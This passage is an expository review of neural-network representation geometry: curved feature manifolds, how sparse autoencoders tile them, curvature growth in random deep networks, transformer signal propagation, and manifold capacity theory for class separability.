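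Evidence that does not rely on PCA is more convincing. In a random walk, once the overall mean is subtracted, the similarity to a given point keeps falling with distance along the walk, so a random walk does not explain ringing, in which the similarity becomes positive again. The cosines Dunefsky and colleagues computed between keys and queries are also highest where the current position matches the target length. The interventions in Haiku and Llama show that the models use these directions, although deleting a set of directions cannot show the shape of the states within it. Bhalla and colleagues report that moving states between values of colour or temperature changes the output smoothly.

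The objection about averaging is harder to answer. Bassi and Tomar warn that a curve of averages may not describe individual tokens. For example, each token's state could sit at one of ten fixed points, with the probability of each point shifting gradually as the count changes. The averages would then trace a smooth curve, but almost no individual state would lie on it.

Todd and colleagues read out three coordinates, trained to match a helix, from individual tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. The ideal helix explained 69% of the variance in these coordinates, so the curve doesn't exist only in the averages. But ten points spaced along the helix could fit just as well. In Haiku, a probe that estimates the character count from single tokens is typically off by five characters, which is too imprecise to distinguish a continuous curve from separate points.

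A representation can also contain a curve that is not one of its basic units. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) applies PCA to the strengths of 12 dictionary features on the days of the year, leaving out the features' directions. It attributes the resulting curves entirely to features that become active together. On that view, the model stores ordinary separate features, and the curve appears because their strengths rise and fall with the date.

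## How do sparse autoencoders handle curved features?

Many of the dictionary features in interpretability research come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network trained to rebuild each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a strength for each dictionary vector, or atom, and its decoder multiplies each atom by its strength and adds the results. Training reduces the squared error of this sum while keeping most strengths at zero. Some designs limit the strengths by penalizing their total (an L1 penalty), while TopK designs keep only the k largest. In most designs, strengths cannot be negative. Each atom is a straight direction, so an SAE can represent a curve only by combining atoms.

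### Two ways to represent a circle

A small group of atoms can represent a whole circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, with their strengths acting as coordinates. If strengths could be negative, two perpendicular atoms in the circle's plane would reproduce every point exactly. Without negative strengths, this takes four atoms, pointing up, down, left and right, and each point uses the two on either side of it.

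A sparse autoencoder can instead use many atoms that each point at one spot on the circle. If only the nearest atom is active, eight evenly spaced atoms leave about 5% of the squared length unexplained, and 24 leave 0.6%.

Four atoms can already reproduce every point on a circle exactly, but an L1 penalty still favours having more, because the active strengths then add up to less. With four atoms, the two active strengths total 1.27 on average. With eight, two neighbouring atoms can still reproduce each point exactly, but the average total falls to 1.05, and with 24 it is 1.006. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) saw this effect when they trained SAEs on a circle in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. The loss kept falling slightly up to dozens of atoms, and each atom was active on a shorter and shorter arc.

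### When does a small group of atoms capture a manifold?

Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a manifold if one fixed group of atoms, no larger than the manifold's linear dimension k, reconstructs every point on it to within a small error. They prove that this happens under three conditions:

- Some k atoms in the dictionary span exactly the subspace that contains the manifold.
- The SAE's reconstruction error on the manifold is small.
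- The cosine between any two atoms in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value.

The limit on the cosine between atoms is 0.33 for a circle and 0.09 for the six-coordinate curve from the first section. The 0.09 limit is strict, because even 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions include a pair with a cosine of about 0.1. The four-atom circle also fails to meet its limit, because opposite atoms have a cosine of −1. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with a step-by-step search that allows negative strengths, so it shows that capture is possible, but not that training will produce it.

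Bhalla and colleagues describe two forms of tiling, the use of many local atoms to represent a manifold. In shattering, each atom covers its own patch of the manifold, and the patches hardly overlap. In dilution, several overlapping atoms are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. The total number of atoms is then much larger than the linear dimension.

### Dilution in synthetic data and in Llama

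To see which of these occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, tori and helices, and placed them at random orientations in 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of four points, each from a different manifold. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms, of which 3 to 25 were active at a time. For each manifold, they kept only as many atoms as its linear dimension and measured how much of the manifold's contribution to the data those atoms reconstructed.

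This score peaked with about four active atoms. When fewer were active, unrelated manifolds shared atoms, and when many more were active, the representation became diluted. But four atoms are too few to capture the manifolds fully, because four of these manifolds together span about ten dimensions on average, and exact reconstruction would take about ten active atoms.

The researchers trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. They tested them on prompts about colours, temperatures, ages, years, weekdays and other graded concepts. Adding atoms kept improving the reconstruction well past each concept's linear dimension, which they interpret as dilution. Some atoms for calendar years followed the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others followed the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire,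 the company behind the study, gives the example of temperature. An atom labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve, and one for extreme heat is active at the other.

Some of the excess has other explanations. Requiring strengths to be nonnegative can double the number of atoms needed. Unlike in the synthetic data, nobody knows which part of a Llama hidden state represents the concept. For example, the weekday prompts also mention a time of day, so some atoms may represent the time instead of the weekday.

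Dilution would help explain why SAEs trained on the same model often learn different atoms. Bhalla and colleagues found that atoms from different SAEs matched poorly in direction, but their activation strengths matched well on inputs from a single manifold.

### Grouping the atoms afterwards

If a manifold is spread over many atoms, researchers can try to regroup them after training. Bhalla and colleagues record only whether each atom is active and fit an Ising model to the resulting patterns. The model gives each pattern a probability proportional to exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ), where sᵢ is 1 if atom i is active and −1 if not. The term hᵢ accounts for how often atom i is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the association between atoms i and j after accounting for all the others.

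Captured manifolds should give positive couplings, because their atoms are active together. Shattered ones should give negative couplings, because one atom's activity rules out the others. Diluted ones should give a mixture. A clustering algorithm therefore groups atoms with strong couplings of either sign, and PCA shows whether each group is low-dimensional. In Llama, this method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found one that nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

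Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising couplings with four simpler measures of similarity, using three atoms each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The cosine between atoms failed to separate the three concepts. But the probability that one atom is active when another is active separated them about as well as the Ising couplings did, so this small test doesn't show that the more complicated Ising model is needed. Bhalla and colleagues also call grouping after training unreliable, because diluted atoms give mixed signals.

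The couplings also can't distinguish a group of features that tiles one manifold from a group of ordinary features that tend to vary together, because separate concepts that directly depend on each other have nonzero couplings too.

Another option is to build the groups in from the start. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) sort atoms into blocks, keep the few blocks with the greatest overall strength, and allow any combination of strengths, including negative ones, within a block. On synthetic sums of manifolds, the three versions of their method recovered 93 to 97% of the variance in each manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. This test favours their method, which assumes exactly this kind of sum. In image models, the concepts they recovered typically had two to four dimensions. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they found that a well-known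 family of neurons that detect curved edges all read from one continuous manifold.

### Does a larger dictionary find new features?

A larger dictionary could use its extra atoms to represent rare features that a smaller one missed, or just to divide common manifolds into finer patches. Michaud and colleagues model how atoms are allocated among features, assuming that each atom serves one feature and that features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then the sum of pᵢL(nᵢ) over all features, where pᵢ is the frequency of feature i, nᵢ is its number of atoms, and L(n) is the loss on a feature with n atoms. They also assume that pᵢ is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), with features ordered from most to least common, and that L(n) is proportional to n^(−β).

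The total loss is lowest when an extra atom would reduce it equally whichever feature received it, which makes nᵢ proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)). If β is greater than α, extra atoms for a common feature soon stop helping, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If β is less than α, the number found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the number of atoms. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger finds only five times as many features. A single manifold can cause this slower growth. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million atoms found just 3 million features.

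Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. When they trained SAEs on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, low enough to cause the problem. But when the points also varied in their distance from the origin, as they would if a feature varied in strength, the loss stopped improving once the SAE had about two atoms per dimension.

The encoder may explain this plateau. In the tested designs, an atom is active when its dot product with the input exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, an atom is active for inputs within 26 degrees of its direction on a circle of radius 1, within 63 degrees on a circle of radius 2, and for no inputs on a circle of radius 0.5. No single threshold limits an atom to a narrow arc at every radius. TopK SAEs instead activate the atoms with the largest dot products, so the reassuring result may not apply to them.

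To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues plotted how often atoms are active in two SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. The frequencies fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they estimated α to be about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their own formula is −(1 + α), so α would be between about −0.4 and −0.3, and the dictionary would keep finding new features. Both estimates rely on the assumption in question, that each feature has one atom.

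They also looked for atoms with nearly identical directions, which tight tiling would produce. They found few in Gemma Scope, and in the SAE they examined closely, the nearest neighbour of each such atom was never active. This is evidence against heavy tiling of curves and surfaces, but weaker evidence against heavy tiling of higher-dimensional manifolds, where the atoms could be further apart. If 10,000 atoms were scattered over a sphere in eight dimensions, the cosine similarity between a typical atom and its nearest neighbour would be only about 0.94.

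### Scaling across 68 layers of Gemma 2

Zaher and colleagues measured how much enlarging the dictionary reduces the error at every layer of two real models. They started from a scaling law that OpenAI researchers had fitted at one layer of a GPT-4 model, in which a dictionary of n atoms has error A·n^(−r) + B. Adding atoms shrinks the first term but not B, and A, r and B all depend on how many atoms are active. With 50 active, OpenAI's value of r was 0.181, so doubling the dictionary cuts the first term by 12%.

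The study covers 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, from all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 of Gemma 2 9B. Only two dictionary sizes are available at every layer: about 16,000 and 65,000 atoms in the 2B model, and 16,000 and 128,000 in the 9B model. Two sizes aren't enough to estimate the rate and the floor separately, so Zaher and colleagues set the floor, B, to zero and fitted one effective exponent per layer. They compared this exponent with four geometric measures: intrinsic dimension, curvature (variance outside the tangent plane), rotation of the tangent plane, and how much local dimension varies within a neighbourhood.

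Curvature was the best single predictor of the exponent, accounting for 98% of its variation between layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. Larger dictionaries helped less where curvature was higher. But the exponent changes smoothly with depth, so a flexible function of depth fits just as well. Zaher and colleagues therefore held out blocks of 6 to 11 consecutive layers, dropped the layer on each side, and predicted the held-out exponents from the remaining layers. In the table, an R² below zero means the predictions were worse than using the average exponent for every layer.

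| Predictor | 2B, fitted R² | 2B, held-out R² | 9B, fitted R² | 9B, held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth (cubic) | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth (spline) | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| All four measures | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

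Geometry does clearly better on held-out layers than polynomials and splines, but those extrapolate badly, so this is a weak test. After the spline in depth was subtracted, geometry predicted none of the remaining variation, though only about 1% remained. The exponents of neighbouring layers have a correlation of 0.96 in one model and 0.99 in the other, so the 68 layers provide far fewer than 68 independent observations. When Zaher and colleagues shifted the exponents along the layers, every shift made the match with geometry worse, but there are so few possible shifts that the p-values are still 0.038 and 0.024.

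An equation fitted to curvature in the 2B model predicted the 9B model's exponents with an R² of 0.92. But both models belong to the same family, and another property that varies similarly with depth might predict the exponents equally well. The measured curvature may also depend partly on the number of neighbours used to compute it.

Google released enough dictionary sizes to estimate the floor at three layers per model. With the floor included, the exponent in the 2B model was nearly the same at all three layers, at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.12 to 0.23 without it. Curvature therefore seems to predict the effective exponent mostly because it predicts the floor. In both models, the three layers ranked in the same order by floor as by curvature and intrinsic dimension, which would happen by chance about one time in 36. Incomplete training could also look like a floor, and the million-atom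 dictionaries received only about a quarter of the training that OpenAI estimates SAEs need.

### Separating dimension from curvature

Dimension and curvature rise and fall together in Gemma, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 synthetic manifolds in which the two varied independently. Each started as a flat patch of 4 to 16 dimensions, and they bent all but 13 controls by adding random waves. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active atoms and dictionaries of 256 to 4,096 atoms.

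A d-dimensional manifold can bend towards as many as d(d + 1)/2 extra directions. Counting both tangent and bending directions, a six-dimensional manifold can have up to 27 and a seven-dimensional one up to 35, which is more than 32 active atoms can span. The main analysis therefore used the 113 curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions. Dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error that remained with 4,096 atoms, and dimension explained 23%. The SAEs reconstructed the flat controls almost perfectly.

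Even with a limited number of active atoms, a large enough ideal dictionary can make the error from curvature as small as desired, because different points can use different atoms. On a circle, for example, one active atom can approximate any point as closely as desired if the dictionary has enough atoms. Zaher and colleagues argue instead that curvature leaves an error floor that even an infinite dictionary cannot remove. If an ideal dictionary of size n covers a d-dimensional manifold with flat patches, the squared error is roughly proportional to the curvature squared times n^(−4/d). The dimension then determines how fast the error falls as the dictionary grows, and curvature multiplies the error at every size, which fits the synthetic results without a floor. In 16 dimensions, doubling the dictionary would cut the error by only 16%, so over the sizes that researchers can train, the slow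 decline could easily be mistaken for a floor.

Each synthetic SAE also had only one manifold to reconstruct, whereas an SAE trained on Gemma has to divide its atoms among many features, some of them very rare. Michaud and colleagues' model shows that a long tail of rare features can make the error fall slowly even if none of them is curved. The Gemma measurements don't distinguish this explanation from the geometric one.

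## Where does curvature come from in an untrained network, and how does training change it?

A network bends its inputs even when its weights are random, so some of the curvature in a trained model such as Gemma 2 may not come from what the model learned. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues calculated how much of this bending to expect in the simplest kind of deep network, which has no residual connections, normalisation or attention (*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, 2016).

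### Random weights and the length map

Each layer of such a network computes h = Wφ(h′) + b from the previous layer's h′, where φ is a nonlinear function, such as tanh, applied to each entry separately. Each weight in W is an independent Gaussian random number with mean 0 and variance σ²/N, where N is the number of neurons per layer. Each bias in b has variance s².

Every entry of h is a sum of many independent terms, so in a wide layer the entries follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0. Its variance q is the average squared entry. In the next layer, q becomes σ²E[φ(√q z)²] + s², where z is a standard Gaussian variable and E denotes the average. Poole and colleagues call this rule the length map. With tanh, the map takes q to a fixed value q*, often within four layers. From then on, every hidden state lies close to a sphere of radius √(Nq*), however long the input was. (Without biases,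 and with σ below 1, the states shrink to zero instead.)

### Order and chaos

A similar rule, the correlation map, follows two inputs at once. For states on the same sphere, their correlation c is the cosine of the angle between them. The next layer's correlation is (σ²E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] + s²)/q*, where u₁ and u₂ are Gaussian variables with variance q* and correlation c. Two identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 always maps to itself. What happens to two nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of the map at that point:

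χ₁ = σ²E[φ′(√q* z)²]

χ₁ is also the factor by which a layer multiplies the squared length of a small difference between two states. If χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and all inputs converge. If χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and nearby inputs move apart until their correlation settles below 1. The boundary, where χ₁ = 1, is called the edge of chaos. Larger weights make chaos more likely, while larger biases make order more likely because they add the same vector to every state.

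Poole and colleagues call the chaos transient because correlations take about 20 layers to settle, and a real network may have fewer layers than that. Their simulations of tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer closely matched both maps.

### A circle sent through the layers

Suppose the inputs form a circle on the sphere of radius √(Nq*). As the angle around the circle changes, the state moves at some speed, and each layer multiplies the square of that speed by χ₁. Each layer therefore multiplies the length of the curve by √χ₁. If χ₁ = 1.5, ten layers make the curve about 7.6 (1.5⁵) times as long.

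If the layers only magnified the circle, its curvature would fall as its length rose. But the sphere stays the same size, so the longer curve has to fold. The new bends come from the curvature of φ itself, through a second number, χ₂ = σ²E[φ″(√q* z)²]. With lengths divided by √N, the squared curvature κ² changes at each layer according to

κ² → 3χ₂/χ₁² + κ²/χ₁

At constant speed, curvature is the size of the acceleration divided by the squared speed. A layer multiplies the squared acceleration by χ₁ and adds 3χ₂ times the fourth power of the speed, where the 3 is the average fourth power of a standard Gaussian variable. The layer also multiplies the fourth power of the speed by χ₁², and dividing the new squared acceleration by this new fourth power gives the formula. Stretching therefore reduces the old curvature, while each layer adds the same amount of new curvature.

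The two effects balance when κ²(1 − 1/χ₁) = 3χ₂/χ₁², which gives

κ² = 3χ₂/(χ₁(χ₁ − 1))

This fixed point exists only in the chaotic phase. There, the curvature at any one point settles, but the total bending, which is the curvature multiplied by the length, keeps growing exponentially because the length does. The error function erf, an S-shaped function similar to tanh, has exact formulas for all these averages. With no biases and σ = 1.95, χ₁ is 1.5, and the recursion gives these values:

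| Layers after the circle | Length (circle = 1) | Curvature (circle = 1) | Total bending, in full turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 9 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 27 |
| 20 | 58 | 3.6 | 205 |

In the ordered phase, local curvature grows without limit because the whole curve shrinks towards a point, but the total bending levels off. At the edge of chaos, the curve's length stays constant and κ² grows by 3χ₂ per layer, so the total bending grows roughly as the square root of depth. Ranking deep networks from the three regimes by local curvature alone would therefore put the ordered network first, even though it maps all its inputs to nearly the same point.

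Two- and three-dimensional projections of the chaotic curve can also mislead, because they make its bends seem to get tighter with depth. Poole and colleagues call this an illusion caused by fitting a high-dimensional curve into a few dimensions.

### Shallow networks and decision boundaries

A network with one hidden layer cannot lengthen a curve this way, whatever its weights. Poole and colleagues prove that if φ never decreases and its values span a range R, the curve's length in the hidden layer is at most N(1 + s₀)R, where s₀ is the largest number of times that the curve reverses direction along any straight line. For a circle and tanh, each neuron's output rises once and falls once, by at most 2 each time, so the length is at most 4N. Divided by √N, this is 4√N. (The paper gives 2√N, but its own formula gives twice that.)

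The bound grows only as the square root of the width. A shallow network at its bound would have to be about 58 times wider to lengthen a curve as much as ten extra layers do at χ₁ = 1.5. In an experiment that fitted waves of different frequencies to the outputs of random networks, adding layers reduced the error at high frequencies, but widening a shallow network to 10,000 neurons did not.

Poole and colleagues also traced decision boundaries back to the input space. A linear classifier on the last layer has a flat boundary in that layer, but the inputs that map to this boundary form a curved surface. In their simulations, some of this surface's principal curvatures grew exponentially with depth. They interpret this as evidence that deep networks can disentangle curved shapes. The result shows that deep networks can flatten very curved boundaries, but the boundaries of a random network have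 no connection to real categories such as cats and dogs.

### ReLU networks and finite width

Many networks use the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its graph is straight except for a corner at zero, so a ReLU network maps a straight line to straight segments that bend only where they join. The curvature recursion does not apply, because φ″ is infinite at the corner, but χ₁ is still defined and equals σ²/2.

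He initialisation, the standard for ReLU networks, sets σ² = 2, so χ₁ is exactly 1. *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* (Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick, 2021) proves that the expected length of a curve then does not grow with depth. If the input and output have the same dimension, the network multiplies the expected length by about exp(−⅝ Σ 1/n), where the sum runs over the widths n of the hidden layers. A hundred hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each would shorten the curve by about 6% on average.

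Many researchers had believed a curve's length grows exponentially with depth. Hanin and colleagues trace this belief to a missing factor of 2 in an earlier theorem and to examples with unrealistically large weights. Weights only 10% too large would make the curve about 14,000 times longer over 100 layers. Depth therefore produces exponential growth only in the chaotic phase.

Finite width also moves the edge of chaos. For a tanh network without biases, infinite-width theory predicts the edge at σ² = 1. According to *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026), a network with 64 neurons per layer instead preserves the typical distance between nearby inputs at σ² = 1.31.

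### Residual connections and normalisation

A residual connection adds a layer's output to its input, which keeps much of the original geometry. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, found that in fully connected tanh networks without normalisation, residual connections slow the cosine between two inputs from an exponential to a polynomial approach to its limit, so a typical network stays near the edge of chaos for many layers. *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks through Partial Jacobians* (2021) found that adding layer normalisation, which rescales each state to a standard length, puts a residual network at the edge of chaos for any initial weights.

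*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) extended this work to transformers that normalise the input to each attention and feedforward step. In these models, the squared length of the residual stream grows in proportion to depth. Normalisation divides by the length, so later blocks respond less to a change of a given size. As a result, the average squared stretching grows only as a power of depth, and that power is at most 1 in the paper's simplified formulas. Going from 10 blocks to 100 would therefore multiply it by at most about 10, whereas exponential growth with χ₁ = 1.5 would multiply it by about 7 × 10¹⁵ over 90 layers.

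Alekseev's theory assumes wide layers, attention spread evenly over all tokens, and equal similarity between every pair of tokens. For a 128-block vision transformer given ordinary images, its predictions for the middle and deep layers were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured values. If a tanh-like function replaces the normalisation, the stretching grows faster than any power of depth but more slowly than an exponential.

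### Attention and untrained language models

Attention mixes tokens from the same text, which nothing in Poole and colleagues' networks does. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) describes two ways this mixing can fail at initialisation. If the random query and key weights are small, each token attends almost equally to all the others, so every output is nearly the same average (rank collapse). If the weights are large, each token attends to only a few others, and which ones depends on the random weights (entropy collapse).

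The transition is sharp for infinitely long sequences. For 1,024 perpendicular tokens of standard length, it occurs when the attention scores have a standard deviation of about 3.7, but in practice the change begins at about half that value. Strong residual connections prevent rank collapse but not entropy collapse. In a test with 60-layer models, those that started in either failure mode did not learn. *Mind the Gap* (2024) shows that longer contexts, like greater depth, make rank collapse worse.

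In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 8 trained language models with 156 copies that had random weights in the transformer blocks. At each layer, they measured how far a document's average state lies from that of other documents, relative to the spread of its own tokens, and the participation ratio of that spread. With small random weights, most copies drifted towards collapse as depth increased, with tokens from the same document bunched together along few directions. With large random weights, most drifted towards noise, where documents were hard to tell apart.

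The trained models all entered a small region between these extremes, usually about a tenth of the way through their layers, and stayed there. In the second half of the layers, the models typically differed from their average position by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 2 to 25 for groups of untrained copies. In Pythia 1.4B, the deep layers moved into the region between training steps 256 and 512. Song and colleagues defined the region partly from the trained models' own states, so finding the models there is weak evidence, but the models' close agreement with one another is still informative.

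None of these studies of transformers tracks curvature. The curvature Zaher and colleagues measured in Gemma 2 rises through the early layers and then levels off, much as it does in the recursion's chaotic phase. But the recursion does not apply to Gemma 2, which has residual connections, normalisation and attention. The same measurement on a copy of Gemma 2 with random weights would show how much of the rise comes from training.

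### Stretching near class boundaries

Researchers study how training changes the geometry by comparing small steps in the input with the resulting steps in a hidden layer. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the hidden state with respect to the input, a small input step δ produces a hidden step of squared length δᵀJᵀJδ. Researchers call the matrix JᵀJ the pullback metric, and the square root of its determinant is the factor by which the network magnifies small areas or volumes.

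Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues prove in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (2023) that how much a very wide random network magnifies the area around an input depends only on the input's distance from the origin. The initial geometry is therefore unrelated to the task, unless the task also depends only on that distance. After they trained small networks to separate two classes divided by a wavy line, magnification was highest near the line.

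They found the same pattern in networks trained on handwritten digits and in a ResNet-34 trained on the photographs of CIFAR-10. As one image was blended into another, magnification peaked near the point where the predicted class changed, and the contrast increased with depth. The peaks also appeared at incorrect boundaries, but not in blends of correctly classified images from one class. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) reports similar stretching in a network that classifies points on a circle.

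Some stretching at the boundary is almost unavoidable in a network's output, because the answer has to change there. The need for stretching is less obvious in hidden layers, since a later layer could make the change. The stretching does not require labels. Barlow Twins, which learns from unlabeled images, also produced it, although SimCLR, another such method, showed no clear pattern.

Most of this evidence comes from blends of images, which are not realistic inputs. As a partial check, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues used generated digits that were ambiguous but looked more natural, and found higher average magnification than for clean digits. They did not establish whether the stretching helps a network classify new images. The stretching could make the network too sensitive to small changes in its input.

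These results concern magnification, which is much easier to compute than curvature. For 784-pixel images, the full description of intrinsic curvature has about 31 billion independent components at each point. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues computed intrinsic curvature only for two-dimensional inputs, where training changed it in ways they found hard to interpret.

### Discrete answers from continuous inputs

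A simpler task makes it possible to separate stretching from bending. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) trained networks to compute a logical function of two bits, such as XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ. An angle encodes each bit, which is 1 on one half of the circle and 0 on the other. The inputs are the cosine and sine of each angle, so they form a torus with no intrinsic curvature.

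When the boundaries are at 0 and 180 degrees, the sines are enough to solve the task, and the trained networks gave the cosines almost no weight. This flattens each circle onto a line segment. The sine changes fastest at the boundaries and has zero slope at the class centres, 90 and 270 degrees. Even a linear layer therefore stretches the regions near the boundaries relative to the rest, although the segment is straight, so stretching near a boundary is not evidence of a curved representation.

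In nonlinear networks, the hidden layer was stretched near the boundaries of both input bits, while the output was stretched only where the answer changes. With AND, for example, crossing the first bit's boundary changes the answer only if the second bit is 1.

The intrinsic curvature of the hidden surface peaked at the class centres, where the flattened circles fold. The height of the peaks depends on the small weights that remain on the cosines. If those weights were zero, the surface would have a sharp crease at the class centres, and its curvature there would be undefined.

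This structure appeared only when the initial weights were small, which forces a network to learn new features. Networks with large initial weights kept mostly random projections of the inputs, and their hidden surfaces were nearly flat, with small random peaks. Both kinds of network learned XOR, but only those with small initial weights gave correct answers on the part of the torus that Brandon and colleagues had left out of training.

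They also added random noise to the angles during training. Near a boundary, the noise may have moved an angle from one side to the other, so the best answer is a probability close to one half. The networks learned these probabilities accurately. With more noise, the stretching near boundaries became weaker and more gradual. The curvature at the class centres also fell, eventually below zero, which means that the surface there became saddle-shaped.

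## Do successive layers separate and shrink the manifolds of different classes?

Stretching the regions near class boundaries should make it easier for later layers to tell the classes apart. In 2007, James DiCarlo and David Cox proposed that the brain's visual system also makes objects easier to tell apart. In its first stages, the neural responses to different objects form manifolds too tangled to be separated by a hyperplane, a flat boundary defined by a weighted sum and a threshold. Under the untangling hypothesis, successive stages reshape the manifolds until a simple readout can separate them with a hyperplane. Chung (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, points out that deep networks for object recognition are arranged similarly, with a linear classifier at the top.

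The accuracy of a linear classifier at each layer is one measure of untangling, but it doesn't show which changes in shape made the classes separable. Manifold capacity theory relates the separability of the classes to the shape of their manifolds.

### From points to class manifolds

Suppose each of P points in N dimensions gets a random label, plus or minus. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted the labelings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) restates his count as 2 Σ C(P − 1, k), summed from k = 0 to N − 1, out of 2ᴾ labelings. (C is the binomial coefficient, and any N of the points must be linearly independent.) The fraction of labelings that can be separated equals the chance of getting at most N − 1 heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin, so it is exactly one half when P = 2N. In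 100 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate more than 99.99% of the labelings of 150 points, half of the labelings of 200, and fewer than 0.1% of the labelings of 250. The capacity is therefore two points per dimension.

Chung and colleagues replaced the points with manifolds. All points of a class get the same label, and the capacity α is the number of classes per dimension at which a hyperplane can still separate half of the random labelings. Its reciprocal, 1/α, is the number of dimensions per class. This is ½ for a single point and D + ½ for a flat sheet that extends without limit in D directions, because the hyperplane must run parallel to all D directions to keep the whole sheet on one side. For any other manifold that spans D linear dimensions, 1/α lies between these two values. If each class is a cloud of M points, the capacity is at least 2/M, the value for points grouped at random.

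### Anchor points, radius and dimension

The vector perpendicular to the hyperplane with the widest margin is a weighted sum of at most one point from each class, which Chung and colleagues call the class's anchor point. It lies in the class or in its convex hull, the smallest set without dents or holes that contains the class. The anchor point moves when the other classes or the labels change. For example, the point that matters for telling vases from cabbages may not matter for telling vases from birdhouses. Averaging over many random arrangements gives two measures of a class's shape, and the positions of the classes give a third:

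- The effective radius R is the typical distance of the anchor points from the class's centre, divided by the centre's distance from the origin.
- The effective dimension D is the average of (t·s)². Here t is a random Gaussian vector in the directions along which the class varies, and s is the unit vector from the centre to the anchor point that t selects. For a ball, s is parallel to t, and the average is the ball's ordinary dimension.
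- The centre correlation is the average absolute cosine between the centres of different classes. A high value lowers capacity, because classes in similar directions are harder to label differently.

For balls with random positions and orientations, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, derived the capacity exactly. Let u be a standard Gaussian number and t the length of a D-dimensional Gaussian vector. Then 1/α is the average of a quantity F that depends on how the ball meets the hyperplane:

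- If u is above Rt, the ball lies clear of the hyperplane and F = 0.
- If u is between −t/R and Rt, the ball touches the hyperplane at one point and F = (Rt − u)²/(1 + R²).
- If u is below −t/R, the whole ball lies in the hyperplane and F = u² + t².

| Balls | Capacity |
|---|---|
| R = 0 (points) | 2 |
| R = 1 | 2/(D + 1) |
| R without limit | 1/(D + ½) |
| D large, R around 1/√D | same as for points that must stay R√D away from the hyperplane |
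| D large, R well above 1/√D | about (1 + R⁻²)/D |

Even small balls greatly reduce capacity when they have many dimensions. With D = 100 and R = 0.1, the capacity is about 0.52, roughly a quarter of the capacity for points. Other shapes with an effective dimension above about 5 have nearly the same capacity as balls with the same R and D, so these formulas also apply to real classes.

### Image networks

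In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) measured these quantities in AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They used 50 classes at a time, and at first only the roughly 100 images per class that AlexNet classified most confidently. Between the input pixels and AlexNet's last feature layer, the effective dimension fell from above 80 to about 20, and the effective radius from above 1.4 to 0.8.

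The approximate formula for large D gives a capacity of (1 + 1/1.4²)/80, or 0.019, for the pixels and (1 + 1/0.8²)/20, or 0.13, for the last layer. In 4,096 dimensions, the number of separable classes rises from about 77 to about 525. The manifolds' lower dimension alone would multiply the capacity by 4, and their smaller radius alone by 1.7.

Cohen and colleagues made the same comparison by replacing the classes with balls. When they kept the radius at its value in the pixel layer and let only the dimension change, the balls had 55% of the full capacity in the last layers. Changing only the radius improved capacity only slightly. The gain in image networks therefore comes mainly from falling dimension, although dimension rises in some of the middle layers. Most of the gain in capacity comes near the end of the network.

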